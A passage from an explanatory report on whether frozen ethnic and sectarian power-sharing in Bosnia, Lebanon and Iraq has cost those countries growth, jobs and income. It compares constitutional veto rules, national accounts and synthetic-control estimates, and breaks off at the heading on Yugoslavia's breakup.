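# The long-run costs of frozen power-sharing in Bosnia, Lebanon and Iraq

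## Frozen power-sharing and what counts as its cost

Bosnia and Herzegovina, Lebanon and Iraq each ended or contained a civil war by dividing the government among ethnic or religious groups. Lebanese members of parliament agreed to do this at Taif, in Saudi Arabia, in 1989, fourteen years into a war. The presidents of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia accepted a similar arrangement for Bosnia at Dayton, Ohio, in 1995. Iraq never had one overall peace deal, but its party leaders have shared out offices by community since the American-led invasion of 2003.

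All three arrangements survive, and all have a reputation for corruption, paralysis and driving young people abroad. It is hard to say how far the arrangements themselves are to blame, because their cost depends on what they are compared with, and people who argue about these countries often have different alternatives in mind.

### Power-sharing and consociation

The political scientist Brendan O'Leary defines power-sharing broadly, as any arrangement that stops one person or organised group from holding all critical power, whether temporarily or permanently. *What Do We Know about Power Sharing after 50 Years?* (Farag, Jung and colleagues, 2022), a review of 373 articles, adopts this definition because it does not tie the idea to particular institutions.

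Consociation is one model of power-sharing, and a more demanding one. The Dutch political scientist Arend Lijphart set it out from 1969 onwards, with Austria, Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland as the main evidence. Many scholars thought democracy close to impossible in a deeply divided society, and these four countries had managed it. Lijphart's explanation was that the leaders of the rival blocs had cooperated at the top. The model has four elements:

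- In a grand coalition, leaders of all the main groups govern together, as Bosnia's presidency of one Bosniak (Bosnian Muslim), one Croat and one Serb is meant to do.
- Under proportionality, groups receive agreed shares of seats, posts or money, as in Belgium, where Flemings and Walloons have a fixed 60 and 40 percent of the legislature.
- With a group veto, one community can stop a decision that threatens it, as three of the five Serb delegates in Bosnia's upper house can begin to do by declaring a bill harmful to a vital interest.
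- With group self-rule, a community runs some of its own affairs, as Iraq's Kurds do through a regional government with its own police.

Scholars call power-sharing corporate when the constitution specifies which groups share power, and liberal when voters decide. Farag and colleagues, following the political scientist Allison McCulloch, class Bosnia and Lebanon as corporate and Iraq as liberal, though the liberal label describes Iraq's legal text better than its practice.

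### What each settlement divided

The negotiators at Taif split Lebanon's parliamentary seats equally between Christians and Muslims, and then proportionately among each side's denominations and among districts. They also shifted executive power from the president to the cabinet. By custom, the president is a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni and the speaker of parliament a Shiite.

Lebanon's important veto is in the cabinet. According to the text in UN Peacemaker's *Taif Accords* (2024), ministers should decide by consent and vote if that fails. "Major issues", including the budget, treaties, senior civil service appointments and the election law, need the support of two-thirds of all ministers. In a cabinet of thirty, eleven ministers can therefore block any of these. They can also bring down the government by resigning, because a cabinet falls if it loses more than a third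 of its members. Gaps in the rules create other blocking points. Annahar's *The Lebanese constitution* recounts that Prime Minister Nawaf Salam asked in a book what happens if the president and prime minister disagree about concluding a treaty.

In 2008, after a military operation by the Shiite movement Hezbollah, Lebanon's main parties reached another deal in Doha. The Library of Congress study *Political Rights of Religious Communities* interprets the deal as an admission that no Lebanese government, however large its majority, can take a major decision without the consent of every major religious community.

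Bosnia's settlement divides territory as well as political offices. The constitution, an annex to the Dayton Agreement, recognises two "Entities": the Federation, where most Bosniaks and Croats live, and the mainly Serb Republika Srpska. The central state has a short list of powers, including foreign policy, customs and monetary policy, and the Entities have the rest. The upper house has five Bosniak, five Croat and five Serb delegates.

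The *Constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina*, as published by the Office of the High Representative (OHR), the international body that oversees the peace, provides several ways to block a law or a presidency decision. A bill fails if two-thirds of the members from either Entity vote against it. Republika Srpska elects 14 of the 42 members of the lower house, so ten of them can block a bill. If most of one people's delegates declare a bill destructive of a vital interest, it needs separate majorities among the Bosniak, Croat and Serb delegates. A member of the presidency who loses a two-to-one vote can refer the decision to an assembly or caucus from their home Entity, which can overturn it by a two-thirds vote.

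Constitutional amendments go through the same parliament and face the same vetoes. They also need a two-thirds majority in the lower house. The Federation's 28 members make up exactly two-thirds, so they could reach that threshold without any votes from Republika Srpska, but the Entity veto could still block an amendment.

Iraq's quota is mostly unwritten. The English text of the constitution, Constitute Project's *Iraq 2005* (2005), sets no sectarian condition for the presidency, the premiership or the cabinet. A president must be Iraqi by birth, over forty and of good reputation, and the largest bloc in parliament nominates the prime minister. But Farag and colleagues note that, by informal agreement, the president is a Kurd, the prime minister a Shiite and the speaker a Sunni. Parties also share out the ministries, a practice known as *muhasasa*, or allotment.

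Iraq's constitution gives a prime minister-designate thirty days to name a cabinet. Ali al-Zaidi took office on 14 May 2026 with fourteen ministers, and key posts stayed empty until the parties could agree. Parliament approved eleven more ministers, including those for interior and defence, on 15 October, according to Xinhua's *Iraqi parliament approves 3 deputy PMs, 11 ministers after 5-month standoff* (2026). Al-Zaidi then announced that the cabinet was complete, but lawmakers said parliament had postponed the vote on a migration minister because the parties still disagreed, according to a Reuters report in Al-Monitor, *Iraq parliament approves remaining cabinet posts, PM deputies* (2026).

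No Iraqi community has a standing written veto over ordinary laws. The drafters created a three-member Presidency Council that had to act unanimously, but they gave it a single term, and three-fifths of parliament could eventually override it. Parties now block mainly by withholding the votes that a government needs. The Kurdistan Region has firmer protection, because no constitutional amendment can reduce its powers over matters not reserved to Baghdad unless its legislature and a majority of its citizens approve.

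### A test for "frozen"

A power-sharing settlement is frozen when the parties can veto changes to its rules as well as ordinary decisions, and no internal route to revising those rules has worked. Anyone can check this in the constitution and newspaper archives by identifying the rule that gives each group its share, whose consent a change would need, and how any attempts at change ended.

A power-sharing arrangement can last a long time without being frozen. The Netherlands shared power among religious and ideological blocs for decades, until those blocs dissolved from below as Dutch society changed. Bassel Salloukh's *The State of Consociationalism in Lebanon* contrasts this history with Lebanon's.

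Lebanon meets the test most clearly. Taif declares the abolition of political sectarianism "a fundamental national objective" and calls for a phased plan and a national council to propose the means. It gave the militias six months to hand over their weapons and the Syrian army two years to help the government restore its authority before redeploying, but it set no date for abolishing sectarianism and left the job to a parliament elected by sectarian quota. According to Peace Accords Matrix's *Taif Accord*, parliament wrote the reforms into the constitution in August 1990, and the president signed them that September. The equal split remains in place.

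People in Lebanon have tried to get out of the system. After mass protests in 2019 and an election in 2022, a quarter of members of parliament counted themselves independents, and thirteen had firm roots in the protest movement. They pushed for reform "largely in vain", according to Leenders (2025), a political scientist at King's College London who calls the system unreformable in the report *Killing the Consociational Goose with the Golden Eggs (1)*. Leenders also quotes Donald Horowitz, a long-standing critic of consociation, who remarked that no one "has yet specified the location of the exit". The one exception in Lebanon is the 2008 Doha agreement, which did change the working rules, but the change took armed force and gave every community a stronger hold over the others.

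Bosnia fits the "frozen" label less well. Its constitution has one amendment, from 2009, which brought the small Brčko District into the text, according to the encyclopedia article *Constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina*. The amendment did not change each people's share of power. Rules below the state level have changed more. After the Constitutional Court ruled in 2000 on the equality of the three peoples, party leaders reached the deal recorded in OHR's *Agreement on the Implementation of the Constituent Peoples’ Decision*, which added vetoes by providing for vital-interest protection inside each Entity.

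The larger difficulty is that Bosnia does not entirely govern itself. The High Representative has imposed laws and dismissed elected officials, so change can bypass the vetoes, and Bosnia's performance partly reflects foreign supervision. That supervision may end soon. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, has confirmed that both the EU and the United States want the office closed, according to Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* (2026).

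Bosnia's settlement may also be breaking down without anyone amending it. Sarajevo Times' *Crishock in UN Report* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the acting High Representative, Louis Crishock, warned the UN Secretary-General that policies pursued from Republika Srpska could lead to the country's de facto dissolution. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Izvještaj Ureda visokog predstavnika u BiH* describes how the Entity's authorities bypass state institutions and set up parallel ones.

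Of the three countries, Iraq fits the description "frozen" least well. Its power-sharing rule is unwritten, so it cannot be formally amended, and in principle the parties could drop it at the next election. The main reason for calling it frozen is that they have kept to it for two decades. Attempts to amend the constitution have also failed. The 2005 text provided for a one-time review under easier conditions than usual: a committee would propose changes within four months, parliament would approve them as a package by absolute majority, and the package would then pass in a referendum unless two-thirds of voters in three or more governorates rejected it. Parliament set up the committee in September 2006, but no amendment has ever reached the voters. The three-governorate veto was a serious threat, since two governorates had rejected the constitution itself by that margin in the 2005 referendum,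 one short of the number needed to defeat it. Iraq's worst sectarian killing came after the constitution took effect, so saying that power-sharing contained a civil war overstates its success in the early years.

### Compared with what?

Estimating the cost of a settlement requires comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened under a stated alternative. Researchers can estimate the counterfactual but cannot observe it, and there are four candidates for Bosnia, Lebanon and Iraq.

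Suppose a country signed a power-sharing deal twenty years ago, at the end of a war, when income per head was $4,000. Income per head is now $8,000. Suppose someone also knew for certain what it would have been today on each of the other paths.

| Alternative | Income per head today | How the settlement looks |
|---|---|---|
| No war ever | $14,000 | a loss of $6,000 |
| Negotiated reform after ten years | $10,000 | a loss of $2,000 |
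| Renewed war after five years | $5,000 | a gain of $3,000 |
| Victory by one side | $6,000 to $11,000 | anything from a gain of $2,000 to a loss of $3,000 |

The country's record is the same in every row: income doubled. What changes is the yardstick, and each yardstick has its own trouble.

Comparison with a country that never went to war mixes the damage done by the war with the damage done by the settlement. Most of the $6,000 gap may already have existed when the settlement was signed, so attributing all of it to the settlement would count war damage as a cost of the peace. The gap is a reasonable measure of the combined cost of the war and its aftermath.

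Comparing frozen power-sharing with negotiated reform isolates the cost of freezing, because both keep the peace and the original bargain and differ only in whether the parties could later revise it. This comparison is also the hardest to estimate for these three countries, because none of them has negotiated such a reform. The $10,000 figure is also too favorable to reform, because it leaves out the risk that an attempt would collapse and restart the fighting.

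Defenders of power-sharing naturally compare it with renewed war. They need to estimate how likely that war was, because a settlement deserves credit for preventing a war only if one might otherwise have happened. Income per head understates the harm war does because it averages only over survivors.

When one side wins, what follows depends on who wins and how they treat the losers. The winner might build an effective state, expel a third of the population, or do both. Average income would not distinguish between these outcomes.

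Much of the disagreement over consociation is about which row of this table applies. Lijphart conceded that consociation is "an expensive type of government", with some inevitable slowness and inefficiency, but thought stability and democracy justified the cost. He was implicitly comparing it with a majority system that excludes some groups and breaks down. Leenders answers that Lebanon's parties went on dividing resources until little was left, so the cost was no longer justified, and compares consociation with a different political system altogether. Because their alternatives differ, the two could agree on every statistic about Lebanon and still disagree about the cost.

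### The suspected chain

Critics usually argue that frozen power-sharing causes a chain of harms. Vetoes make decisions slow or impossible. Quotas give parties control of ministries, which they use for patronage, handing out jobs, contracts and services in return for political loyalty. State capacity, meaning a government's ability to raise revenue, make decisions and deliver services, declines or never develops. Businesses that cannot count on electricity or courts invest less, and the economy grows slowly. People with skills they can sell elsewhere leave. Leenders makes a version of this argument about Lebanon, from veto powers through corruption to a shrinking economy and migration.

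This story is a plausible hypothesis. Each link in it could hold or fail separately, and most have a rival explanation. War damages states and economies whatever the peace terms. Bosnians live close to much richer labour markets, Iraq's budget follows the oil price, and Lebanon took in huge numbers of refugees from Syria's war. Slow growth or emigration in any of these countries would be evidence against power-sharing only if similar places without it did better.

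Salloukh argues that the Swiss and the Dutch had working bureaucracies before they adopted formal power-sharing, whereas Lebanon's politicians adopted it while the state was still forming and used it to capture the institutions. If that is right, power-sharing did the damage in Lebanon, but the same rules might do little harm to a state that already works. A sceptic could argue from the same history that a weak state would have disappointed its citizens under almost any constitution.

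Emigration may help sustain the freeze as well as being one of its costs. Leenders argues that money from abroad, including remittances from emigrants, helped keep Lebanon's arrangement going long after the country's own economy could no longer pay for it.

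## National accounts: growth in Bosnia, Lebanon and Iraq

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Economists adjust it for inflation to measure "real" growth, and divide it by the population to get income per head. If vetoes and patronage discourage investment, the damage should eventually appear in these figures. The records of Bosnia, Lebanon and Iraq look poor compared with several other countries, but some of the growth and decline would probably have happened under any constitution.

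### Bosnia beside its neighbours

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, compares countries in purchasing power standards, a unit that corrects for price differences. On this measure, Bosnia's income per head was 35 percent of the EU average in 2024, the lowest of the six candidate countries for which Euronews (2026) gives figures. Eurostat's first estimates for 2025 put Bosnia at 36 percent, according to *GDP and AIC per capita in purchasing power standards for 2025* (2026) by Monstat, Montenegro's statistical office. The last column of the table gives dollar figures from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), as reported in Euronews Albania's *Per Capita Income at $11,000 a Year, Albania Ranks 83rd Globally*.

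| Country | Percent of EU average, 2024 | Percent of EU average, 2025 | Dollars per head, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 35 | 36 | 9,500 |
| Albania | 42 | 43 | 11,000 |
| North Macedonia | 42 | 43 | 10,400 |
| Serbia | 52 | 52 | 15,300 |

Albania is the most awkward comparison for Bosnia. Euronews Albania reports that Albania once ranked below both Bosnia and North Macedonia in dollar income but has now passed them. Dollar rankings move with exchange rates as well as output, but Albania is also seven points ahead of Bosnia on Eurostat's measure.

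Bosnia has still gained on the EU. The think tank Bruegel found that every candidate country except Ukraine has moved somewhat closer to the EU average since 2003, though at very different speeds (reported in bne IntelliNews, *Western Balkans gradually gaining on EU economies, but Ukraine falls further behind*). Even if Bosnia gained a point on the EU average every year, it would need sixteen years to reach Serbia's present level.

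Bosnia's recent growth does not suggest that it is about to catch up with its neighbours. The spring edition of the World Bank's *Western Balkans Regular Economic Report* (2026) puts Bosnia's growth at 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.1 percent in 2025. The autumn edition puts growth across the six Western Balkan economies at 2.6 percent in 2025 and forecasts 3.1 percent for 2026.

Small gaps like these are hard to interpret because the statistics are uncertain. The Council of the EU puts Bosnia's 2024 growth at 2.6 percent, while the World Bank puts it at 3.2 percent. That difference is larger than the gap between Bosnia and its region in 2025.

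Bosnians also consume more than their output would suggest. The Agency for Statistics of Bosnia and Herzegovina put actual individual consumption, which covers what households buy and the services governments provide to them, at 41 percent of the EU average in 2024, six points above the GDP figure. Money from relatives abroad is one likely reason. GDP per head therefore somewhat overstates the gap in living standards between Bosnia and the EU, though it is still a fair guide to how little the country produces.

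### Lebanon's rebound, boom and collapse

Lebanon's economy grew by an average of 4.4 percent a year from 1992 to 2014, according to *Lebanon* (2015), the World Bank's diagnosis of the country's development problems. That is a respectable rate for a country with a reputation for paralysis, but growth swung very widely over the period.

| Period | Average growth per year (percent) | What happened |
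|---|---|---|
| 1991–95 | 12.9 | Reconstruction after the civil war |
| 1996–2000 | 2.4 | Conflict with Israel and worry about public debt |
| 2001–04 | 4.1 | Donor conferences restored confidence |
| 2005–06 | 2.2 | Assassination of Rafic Hariri, then war with Israel |
| 2007–10 | 9.2 | Deposits from abroad and a property boom |
| 2011–14 | 1.7 | End of the property boom and war in Syria |

The early growth in the first row partly reflects Lebanon's recovery from the civil war, which had halved its GDP. When a shop or a port reopens after a war, its output counts as growth, even though the country is only regaining what it had before. Almost any settlement that stopped the fighting would have produced some of this growth.

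The average growth rate therefore depends heavily on the starting year. Weighting the periods in the table by their length gives an average of about 5.9 percent from 1991 and about 4 percent from 1996. The World Bank's 4.4 percent leaves out 1991. These averages are consistent only if output rose by roughly 40 percent in the first year or two of peace.

The World Bank judged Lebanon's recovery strong compared with those of other countries emerging from war, although GDP took about a generation to regain its pre-war level. In 2010, growth alone would have given little reason to condemn the Taif settlement.

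But much of Lebanon's later growth depended on deposits from abroad. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Country Report* (2026), the central bank kept interest rates high on these deposits, and capital flowed in until the model collapsed in 2019. GDP counts a new apartment block as output whether the buyer paid from savings or with a loan funded by deposits that the bank would later be unable to return. A growth average that stops in 2014 therefore includes the boom but not the collapse.

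Lebanon's economy shrank by nearly 40 percent between 2019 and the end of 2024, according to the World Bank's *Lebanon Economic Monitor* (2025). The Lebanese pound lost 98 percent of its value, and the banks became insolvent. War between Israel and Hezbollah then added to the damage, and output fell by 7.1 percent in 2024.

Lebanon began to recover in 2025, when the World Bank now estimates that output grew by 4.2 percent, but the Bank expects output to fall by 6.4 percent in 2026 (L'Orient Today, *World Bank sees Lebanese GDP shrinking by more than 6% in 2026*, 2026). If output in 2019 was 100, these figures imply a little over 60 in 2024, about 63 in 2025 and about 60 in 2026. Even if Lebanon returned to growth of 4.4 percent a year, it would need about twelve years to get back to 100.

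GDP figures cannot show how much of this the power-sharing settlement caused. The World Bank estimates that the latest conflict will lower growth in 2026 by 10.4 percentage points, which implies that Lebanon would otherwise have grown by about 4 percent. A critic could still blame the settlement for the war, because Lebanon's government was never strong enough to stop Hezbollah from fighting on its own initiative. A defender could blame Israel, Iran and Syria.

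The output figures are rough. The World Bank's *Fragile Stabilization Fuels Growth in Lebanon* (2025) forecast growth of 4.7 percent for 2025, but the Bank later estimated 3.5 percent and then 4.2 percent. Its economists also track indirect measures of output, such as cement deliveries, cleared cheques and the brightness of lights at night.

### Iraq with and without oil

Oil made up an estimated 53 percent of Iraq's real GDP in 2025, 88 percent of government revenue and 91 percent of goods exports, according to the World Bank's April 2026 outlook for the region. Iraq's total growth therefore depends mostly on how many barrels the country can pump and ship.

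In the first nine months of 2025, Iraq's GDP was 2.4 percent lower than a year earlier. Oil output in the national accounts fell by 5.7 percent because the producers' group OPEC+ was limiting production, while the rest of the economy grew by 1.5 percent. Production recovered late in the year, and the full-year decline was 0.7 percent.

Then the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 cut off the route for most of Iraq's oil. Production fell to 1.3 million barrels a day, less than a third of its earlier level. In April the World Bank forecast that GDP would shrink by 8.6 percent in 2026 and grow by 10.7 percent in 2027. Amwal Al Ghad's *IMF sees Iraq's economy contracting 6.8% in 2026* reports a similar IMF forecast, with a fall of 6.8 percent followed by growth of 11.3 percent. The World Bank's two figures would leave output only about 1 percent above its 2025 level. The 2027 growth would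 therefore be mostly recovery, like Lebanon's in 1991, and quoting it alone would be misleading.

These totals are a poor guide to a country's constitution, as figures from other oil producers show. Kuwait is a monarchy that does not divide its government by sect, yet the World Bank forecast that its economy would shrink by 6.4 percent in 2026 and grow by 13.5 percent in 2027, a forecast much like Iraq's. Libya has rival governments and no unified budget, yet its economy grew by 13.4 percent in 2025 because oil production rose.

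Non-oil growth is a better measure of how well Iraq's economy works, though oil affects that too. Real GDP values each barrel at a fixed price, so a fall in the oil price affects it indirectly, through the government's budget. Iraq's oil revenue fell by 11.8 percent in 2025, the government paid some bills late, and the resulting shortage of cash helped slow the non-oil economy, as did shortages of water and electricity. Non-oil growth of 1.5 percent is probably slower than population growth, which would mean that non-oil output per person fell.

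The shortages of electricity and water could reflect the weak state that critics of *muhasasa* describe, or war damage and drought. The World Bank does link one economic problem, the delayed budget law, directly to the bargaining over posts, which slowed the formation of a government after the November 2025 election. It does not estimate how much the delay reduced output.

### Dividing by an uncertain number of people

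Emigration can raise income per head without making anyone richer. Suppose 100 people together produce $1 million a year, or $10,000 each. If ten of them who have no jobs move abroad, the remaining 90 still produce $1 million, and income per head rises to about $11,100. If the ten were instead engineers who each produced $25,000, income per head would fall to about $8,300.

Bosnia's latest gain may be partly of this kind. A rise from 35 to 36 percent of the EU average is a relative gain of about 3 percent. Bosnia's total output grew by only 2.1 percent in 2025, and the EU's economy grew too, so output growth cannot explain all of the gain. The World Bank reports that emigration and ageing are shrinking Bosnia's workforce, and a smaller population could account for some of the rest. Rounding or revised price comparisons could too, so a one-point rise may not mean much.

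Income per head also leaves out what happens to people who emigrate. If a Bosnian nurse triples her salary by moving to Germany, Bosnia's average does not include her gain. Immigration can distort the average too. Most of the Syrians who fled to Lebanon were poor, so adding them to the population probably lowered income per head without necessarily making any Lebanese person poorer.

Lebanon's population is uncertain because the government has not held a census since 1932. The World Bank divides a GDP of $30.6 billion by 5.8 million people and gets $5,229 per head for 2025. If the true population were 5 million, the same GDP would give about $6,100 per head; if it were 6.5 million, about $4,700. Lebanon could therefore be richer or poorer per head than Jordan, whose figure is $5,261.

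### Poverty and jobs

Growth in Lebanon did little for the poor even before the collapse. The World Bank reported in 2015 that about 28 percent of the population was poor throughout the quarter-century after the civil war, and between 7.5 and 10 percent was extremely poor. However, the Bank warned that the surveys used different methods and samples and are a weak basis for comparing years, so the finding that poverty stayed flat is plausible but imprecise.

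This was partly because growth created few jobs for Lebanese citizens. The World Bank found that employment responded weakly to growth, even by the standards of the Middle East and North Africa, and that jobs increased more slowly than the number of people looking for work. Property and construction made up 17.1 percent of GDP between 2004 and 2011 but employed only 7.8 percent of the Lebanese workforce between 2004 and 2009, because builders mostly hired cheaper foreign labour. Only about one worker in three had a formal job.

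Poverty in Lebanon has risen since 2019. The World Bank's simulations for five of the country's governorates put it at about 37 percent in 2024 and 36 percent in 2025. This rise can be absent from international tables. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's 2026 report lists a poverty rate of 0.1 percent, measured against a much lower line of $3.65 a day, and has no figure for income per head adjusted for purchasing power.

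Iraq's national poverty rate fell from 18.9 percent in 2012 to 17.5 percent in 2023–24, a small improvement for a major oil exporter. The war against Islamic State took place in those years and would have hurt the poor under any form of government. Unemployment is 13.5 percent, and only 38 percent of working-age Iraqis are in the labour force. Many young people want a government job, and the private sector is too small to absorb the rest. That fits the argument about patronage, but Jordan, which does not have Iraq's quota system, had 21.4 percent unemployment in the third quarter of 2025.

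Bosnia has one of the lowest employment rates and one of the highest unemployment rates in the Western Balkans, according to World Bank findings reported in N1's *Bosnia’s economic outlook dims amid stagnant reforms and rising inflation* (2026). Years of emigration should have made jobs easier to find for those who stayed, so a shortage of vacancies is probably not the only problem. The World Bank also cites low productivity and skills that do not match what employers need.

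### Who fell behind whom

Bosnia's income per head has fallen behind Albania's and remains far behind Serbia's. Lebanon has fallen much further. According to the World Bank's 2015 diagnosis, its income per head in 2013, adjusted for purchasing power, matched that of a group that included Turkey, Romania and Mexico. Turkey is now at 72 percent of the EU average, while Lebanon's dollar income is about the same as Jordan's. Iraq has no obvious peer, but its income of $5,526 per head is barely above that of Jordan, which has almost no oil.

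None of this establishes that power-sharing was the cause. North Macedonia, seven points ahead of Bosnia, has shared power between Macedonians and Albanians since a peace agreement in 2001. If power-sharing alone explained Bosnia's position, North Macedonia should have had similar trouble. Bosnia might have done worse because its rules are so rigid, or because its war was far more destructive.

Croatia's GDP per person is 78 percent of the EU average. Unlike Bosnia, Croatia won most of its war on the battlefield, in 1995, and most of the Serbs in the territory it recaptured fled. It was also richer than Bosnia before the fighting and has since joined the EU, so its lead over Bosnia reflects all of these differences.

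Venezuela, which was in Lebanon's old peer group, has since suffered an even deeper collapse without sectarian quotas. Bad monetary policy and unpayable debts can ruin a country with or without power-sharing. To isolate the effect of the settlement, researchers would need a country that matched Lebanon's income, debts, war damage and neighbours but had a different constitution. No such country exists, so economists have tried to construct one statistically.

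## Modelled alternatives: estimates of lost income

Estimates of what sectarian politics or ethnic war cost Lebanon and the former Yugoslavia range from about 5 percent of income per head to more than half, mainly because the studies measure different things. Journalists have reported some of these figures as the cost of power-sharing itself. None of the studies measures the effect of freezing a power-sharing settlement, but some help narrow down how much a freeze could cost.

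Three of the studies use synthetic control, a method that Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced in 2003 to estimate the economic cost of conflict in the Basque Country. The method builds a weighted average of other countries or regions that matches a place before an event, then uses that average to estimate how the place would have fared without the event.

### How synthetic control works

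Suppose a researcher wants to know how a political shock in a known year affected a country's income per head.

1. The researcher chooses a donor pool, which is a set of countries that the shock did not affect.
2. For the years before the shock, the researcher collects figures that help to predict income, such as investment, schooling, the size of industry and past income itself. This covers the country and every donor.
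3. A computer searches for the weights that make the mix of donors look most like the country on those figures. No weight can be negative and the weights must add up to one, so the mix is an ordinary weighted average. Figures that predict income well count for more in the search.
4. The researcher keeps the weights fixed and applies them to the donors' incomes after the shock. The result is the counterfactual.
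5. The researcher subtracts the counterfactual from the country's actual income in each year.

The subtraction in the last step is:

gap in year t = Yₜ − (w₁Y₁ₜ + w₂Y₂ₜ + … + wₙYₙₜ)

Here Yₜ is the country's actual income per head, Y₁ₜ to Yₙₜ are the donors' incomes in the same year, and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. Suppose country A, with an income of $8,000, has a weight of three-quarters, and country B, with $16,000, has a weight of one-quarter. The counterfactual is $6,000 + $4,000 = $10,000. If the country itself earns $9,000, the gap is minus $1,000, a loss of 10 percent.

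Some gap nearly always opens up, because no mix of other countries will track a real one forever. Researchers use a placebo test to judge whether a gap is unusually large. They pretend that the shock struck one of the donors, build a synthetic version of that donor from the others, and measure the gap. After doing this for every donor, they calculate:

p = (number of donors with a larger gap than the real country's) ÷ (number of donors)

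If one of eleven donors has a larger gap, p is 1/11, or about 9 percent, which is roughly how often a gap of this size appears where no shock occurred. Researchers can also move the shock to an earlier, false date. If a gap opens there too, the match was already failing before the real shock.

A low p-value is good evidence that something unusual happened to the country after the chosen date, but it is little help in identifying what it was. If a war, a bank collapse and a new constitution all arrive in the same decade, the gap includes the effects of all three. The counterfactual is also distorted if the donor countries suffer shocks of their own.

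Synthetic control also suits frozen settlements poorly because it needs an event with a date, and a freeze consists of years in which the parties change nothing. A researcher could use the date the parties signed the settlement, but Lebanon and Bosnia were both at war in the years before, and no peaceful country's income moved as theirs did.

### Lebanon's crises of 2005 to 2008

*The economic cost of political instability* (Salti 2013) measures the cost of a series of crises in Lebanon that began with the assassination of former prime minister Rafic Hariri in February 2005. More assassinations followed, then the 2006 war with Israel, a battle between the army and Islamists in the Nahr al-Bared refugee camp in 2007, and street fighting in May 2008 that ended with the Doha deal.

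Salti considered eleven possible donors, including Jordan, Tunisia, Croatia and Georgia. The comparison used income, investment, population density and the shares of different industries in output from 2000 to 2004. Bosnia received a weight of 75.1 percent, Malta 24.9 percent and the other nine countries zero.

| Year | Lebanon's income per head against the counterfactual | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
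| 2005 | −$360 | −3.8 |
| 2006 | −$665 | −6.9 |
| 2007 | −$640 | −6.3 |
| 2008 | +$30 | about 0 |
| 2009 | +$648 | +5.5 |
| 2010 | +$1,260 | +10.0 |

Salti summarised this as an average loss of 5 percent during the instability and a gain of 6 percent once calm returned.

Bosnia makes up three-quarters of the synthetic Lebanon, and it has ethnic quotas and vetoes of its own. The counterfactual therefore already includes whatever power-sharing cost Bosnia. If power-sharing slowed both economies equally, the estimate would miss the effect completely. Salti set out to measure the cost of political crises, and the 5 percent is best understood as the cost of a crisis in one power-sharing country compared with a calmer period in another.

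Lebanon lost $1,665 per head in the three bad years and gained $1,938 in the next three, a net gain of $273. Neither figure is reliable. The worst year was 2006, when Israel bombed and blockaded the country, so a foreign war caused much of the loss.

The gain coincided with the global financial crisis. As Salti notes, Lebanese abroad and Arab investors moved money out of troubled Western banks and into Lebanese ones. Those deposits fed the boom that ended in the collapse of 2019, nine years after Salti's figures stop. Salti's figures also imply that income in the synthetic Lebanon rose only about 5 percent between 2007 and 2010, so Lebanon pulled ahead partly because the crisis slowed growth in the donor countries, Bosnia and Malta among them.

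The gains of 2009 and 2010 followed the Doha deal, which strengthened the vetoes. They are better evidence that ending street fighting helps an economy in the short run than that more rigid power-sharing does. Six years is too short to show the vetoes' later effects.

Salti also looked at monthly figures for cement deliveries, building permits, cheques, bank deposits, trade and airport traffic. Hariri's assassination and the 2006 war clearly affected these figures, while the other crises had little visible effect. After the assassination, the interest rate on treasury bills jumped from 6.69 to 7.75 percent and savers moved from Lebanese pounds into dollars. Salti concluded that individual industries seemed resilient but that the crises had a cost visible only in national income. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that the two large shocks did most of the damage and the rest of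 the gap depends on how well Bosnia and Malta stand in for Lebanon.

The match was loose in places. Services made up 71 percent of Lebanon's output but 63 percent of the synthetic version's, and five years is a short period for fitting the model. Salti reported no placebo test, though with only eleven donors, such a test could have given only a rough answer.

### Lebanon since the 1950s

*Long-term effects of sectarian politics* (Emery and Spruk, 2024) applies the same method over a much longer period and finds a far larger loss. It takes a 1956 uprising between Maronite Christian and Sunni Muslim factions as its starting event and matches Lebanon with other countries on growth before that year. The abstract puts Lebanon's income per head from then to the present at an average of 57 percent below the counterfactual, which means the synthetic Lebanon earned about 2.3 times as much as the real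 one. A summary of the article by the database company EBSCO gives a range of 41 to 59 percent. The two versions are compatible if 57 percent is the main estimate and the range comes from variations on it.

The date is puzzling. *Trapped by Consociationalism* (Makdisi and Marktanner, 2008) dates Lebanon's limited civil conflict of that decade to 1958, after Egypt and Syria had united and the Iraqi monarchy had fallen. Historians generally use that date too. Two years make little difference to an average over six decades, but if the gap opened in 1956 or 1957, the fighting of 1958 cannot have caused it. Spruk has also since described the event differently. *Ethnic conflicts, civil war and economic growth* (Kešeljević, Nikolić and Spruk, 2025) lists the study as one about "the rise of Hezbollah and sectarian clashes", and Hezbollah emerged in the 1980s.

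Whichever of these dates is used, the study does not measure the effect of power-sharing. Lebanon had divided its offices by sect since independence in 1943, so it already shared power in the pre-1956 years that Emery and Spruk used for matching. The Taif settlement came more than thirty years after the event they study.

The income gap that Emery and Spruk estimate also includes the effects of later events in Lebanon, including a civil war that halved its GDP. They report that later shocks do not seem to drive the result and that it holds in placebo tests across countries and dates. Those tests are good evidence that Lebanon's decline was unusual, but a country whose economy halved would look unusual from almost any starting point before 1975.

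Emery and Spruk could reply that the civil war resulted from the earlier conflict, in which case its damage belongs in the total. The 57 percent figure depends on this. Makdisi and Marktanner instead argue that the 1967 Arab-Israeli war and the growing power of Palestinian armed groups in Lebanon put the system under more strain than it could absorb. They also report that the economy grew by 6 to 7 percent a year before the civil war. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that sectarian politics had already done most of its harm by 1975, although the donor countries may have grown quickly too.

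Small differences in growth also add up to large gaps over long periods. A country that grows 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly than its counterfactual is 14 percent behind after ten years and 59 percent behind after sixty. Estimated benefits can grow large in the same way. *The Economic Dividends of Peace* (Kovac and Spruk, 2025) estimated that by 2011 Egypt's income per head was 82 percent higher than it would have been without the 1978 Camp David Accords with Israel, which amounts to about 1.8 extra points of growth a year for 33 years. Peace may well have helped Egypt, but many other things could also have set it apart from its donor countries over that time.

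### The breakup of Yugoslavia

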